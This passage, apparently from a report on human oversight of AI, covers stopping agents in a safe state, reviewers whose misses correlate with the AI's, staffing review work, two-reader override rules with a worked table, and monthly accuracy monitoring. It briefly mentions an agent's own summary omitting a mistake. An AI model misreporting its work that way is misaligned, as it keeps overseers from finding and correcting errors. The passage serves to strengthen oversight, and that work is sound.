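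Loans wait while a loan officer is at lunch, but an agent with permission to continue keeps working while its supervisor is away. The supervisor's main power is then to stop it, which helps little if they notice the problem only after the money has left the account. Stopping an agent can also do damage, for example when it is halfway through moving records from one system to another. Article 14 therefore calls for a halt "in a safe state", which engineers have to build in beforehand.

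A supervisor who approves steps one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. Copying a payroll file to a shared folder may be harmless, and so may making the folder public, but doing both could publish the payroll. The supervisor therefore needs to know what the agent has already done and what it plans to do next.

Reviewers may also share the agent's errors. An organisation might use a second AI model to check the first, or a person might rely on the agent's own summary of its work. A summary that leaves out a mistake gives the reader no chance to find it. As for the second model, suppose that each of two reviewers misses a share m of errors, and that their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

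m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss half of all errors and their misses are independent, 25% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.6, 40% do, so adding the second reviewer reduces the share missed by only 10 percentage points instead of 25. Vaccaro and colleagues checked their automated pipeline with a model from a different family, but note that models from different families may still make similar errors. People's errors are not fully independent either if they all learned the task from the same AI.

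### What this means for staffing

No field trial seems to compare whole ways of organising review, so the following recommendations are inferences from the formula and studies above.

Employers should choose reviewers by how well they catch errors on the task itself. Years of practice are a reasonable first guess, because experience was associated with a higher q in mammography, but employers still need to measure q. Estimating it to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 wrong recommendations, and an AI that is right 95% of the time would need about 2,000 cases to produce that many. Planting known errors is faster, provided that someone removes them before they can do harm. Employers also have to measure p, because a reviewer with a high q may be rejecting everything.

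Organisations should choose reviewers more for their practice in examining cases than for their rank, but reviewers need enough authority to stop the system. If only a senior manager can stop it, the person who notices a problem may hesitate to ask, especially if a needless stop would count against them. One solution is to let practised reviewers stop the system themselves and have senior staff decide afterwards whether to restart it.

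Organisations should base the number of reviewers on how long a proper check takes. If an AI produces 400 recommendations a day and each needs three minutes, checking them all takes 20 hours. One person working an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. If the employer can't afford more staff, giving that person the 100 most doubtful cases, with nearly five minutes for each, would be better than claiming that someone has reviewed all 400.

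A second reviewer can help a lot, depending on the rule for combining the two reviewers' views. The table uses the very experienced radiologists' figures, treats each review as a yes-or-no decision to override, and assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes.

| Rule | AI errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 46% | 18% | 72% |
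| Override if either reader wants to | 70% | 32% | 69% |
| Override only if both readers want to | 21% | 3% | 87% |

Requiring two readers to agree before overriding the AI catches fewer errors but overturns far fewer right answers. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, one reader would reduce accuracy to 75%, while two who must agree would raise it to about 82%. The rule doesn't help inexperienced readers, whose break-even AI accuracy stays at 49%, because they are about as likely to overrule a right suggestion as a wrong one. If missing an error is much worse than a false alarm, it may still be better to let either reader override.

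It is optimistic to assume that the two readers are independent, since both see the same scan and the same AI suggestion. It should help if they work separately and perhaps form a view before seeing the AI's. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches requires separate verification, which makes sense for the same reason.

When an AI is so accurate that people can't improve its decisions by reviewing each case, they can still monitor its accuracy. Suppose a system is normally right 95% of the time and experts establish the right answer for 100 randomly chosen cases a month. If they suspend the system whenever they find 11 or more errors, they will raise a false alarm in about 1% of months. If its accuracy falls to 85%, they will notice within the month about 90% of the time. This takes far fewer hours than reviewing every case, and nobody has to overrule a recommendation on the spot. It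 doesn't protect people who receive wrong decisions in the meantime, so they still need a way to appeal. It also requires experts who can work out the right answer without the AI, so an employer that stops training them will eventually lose this check.
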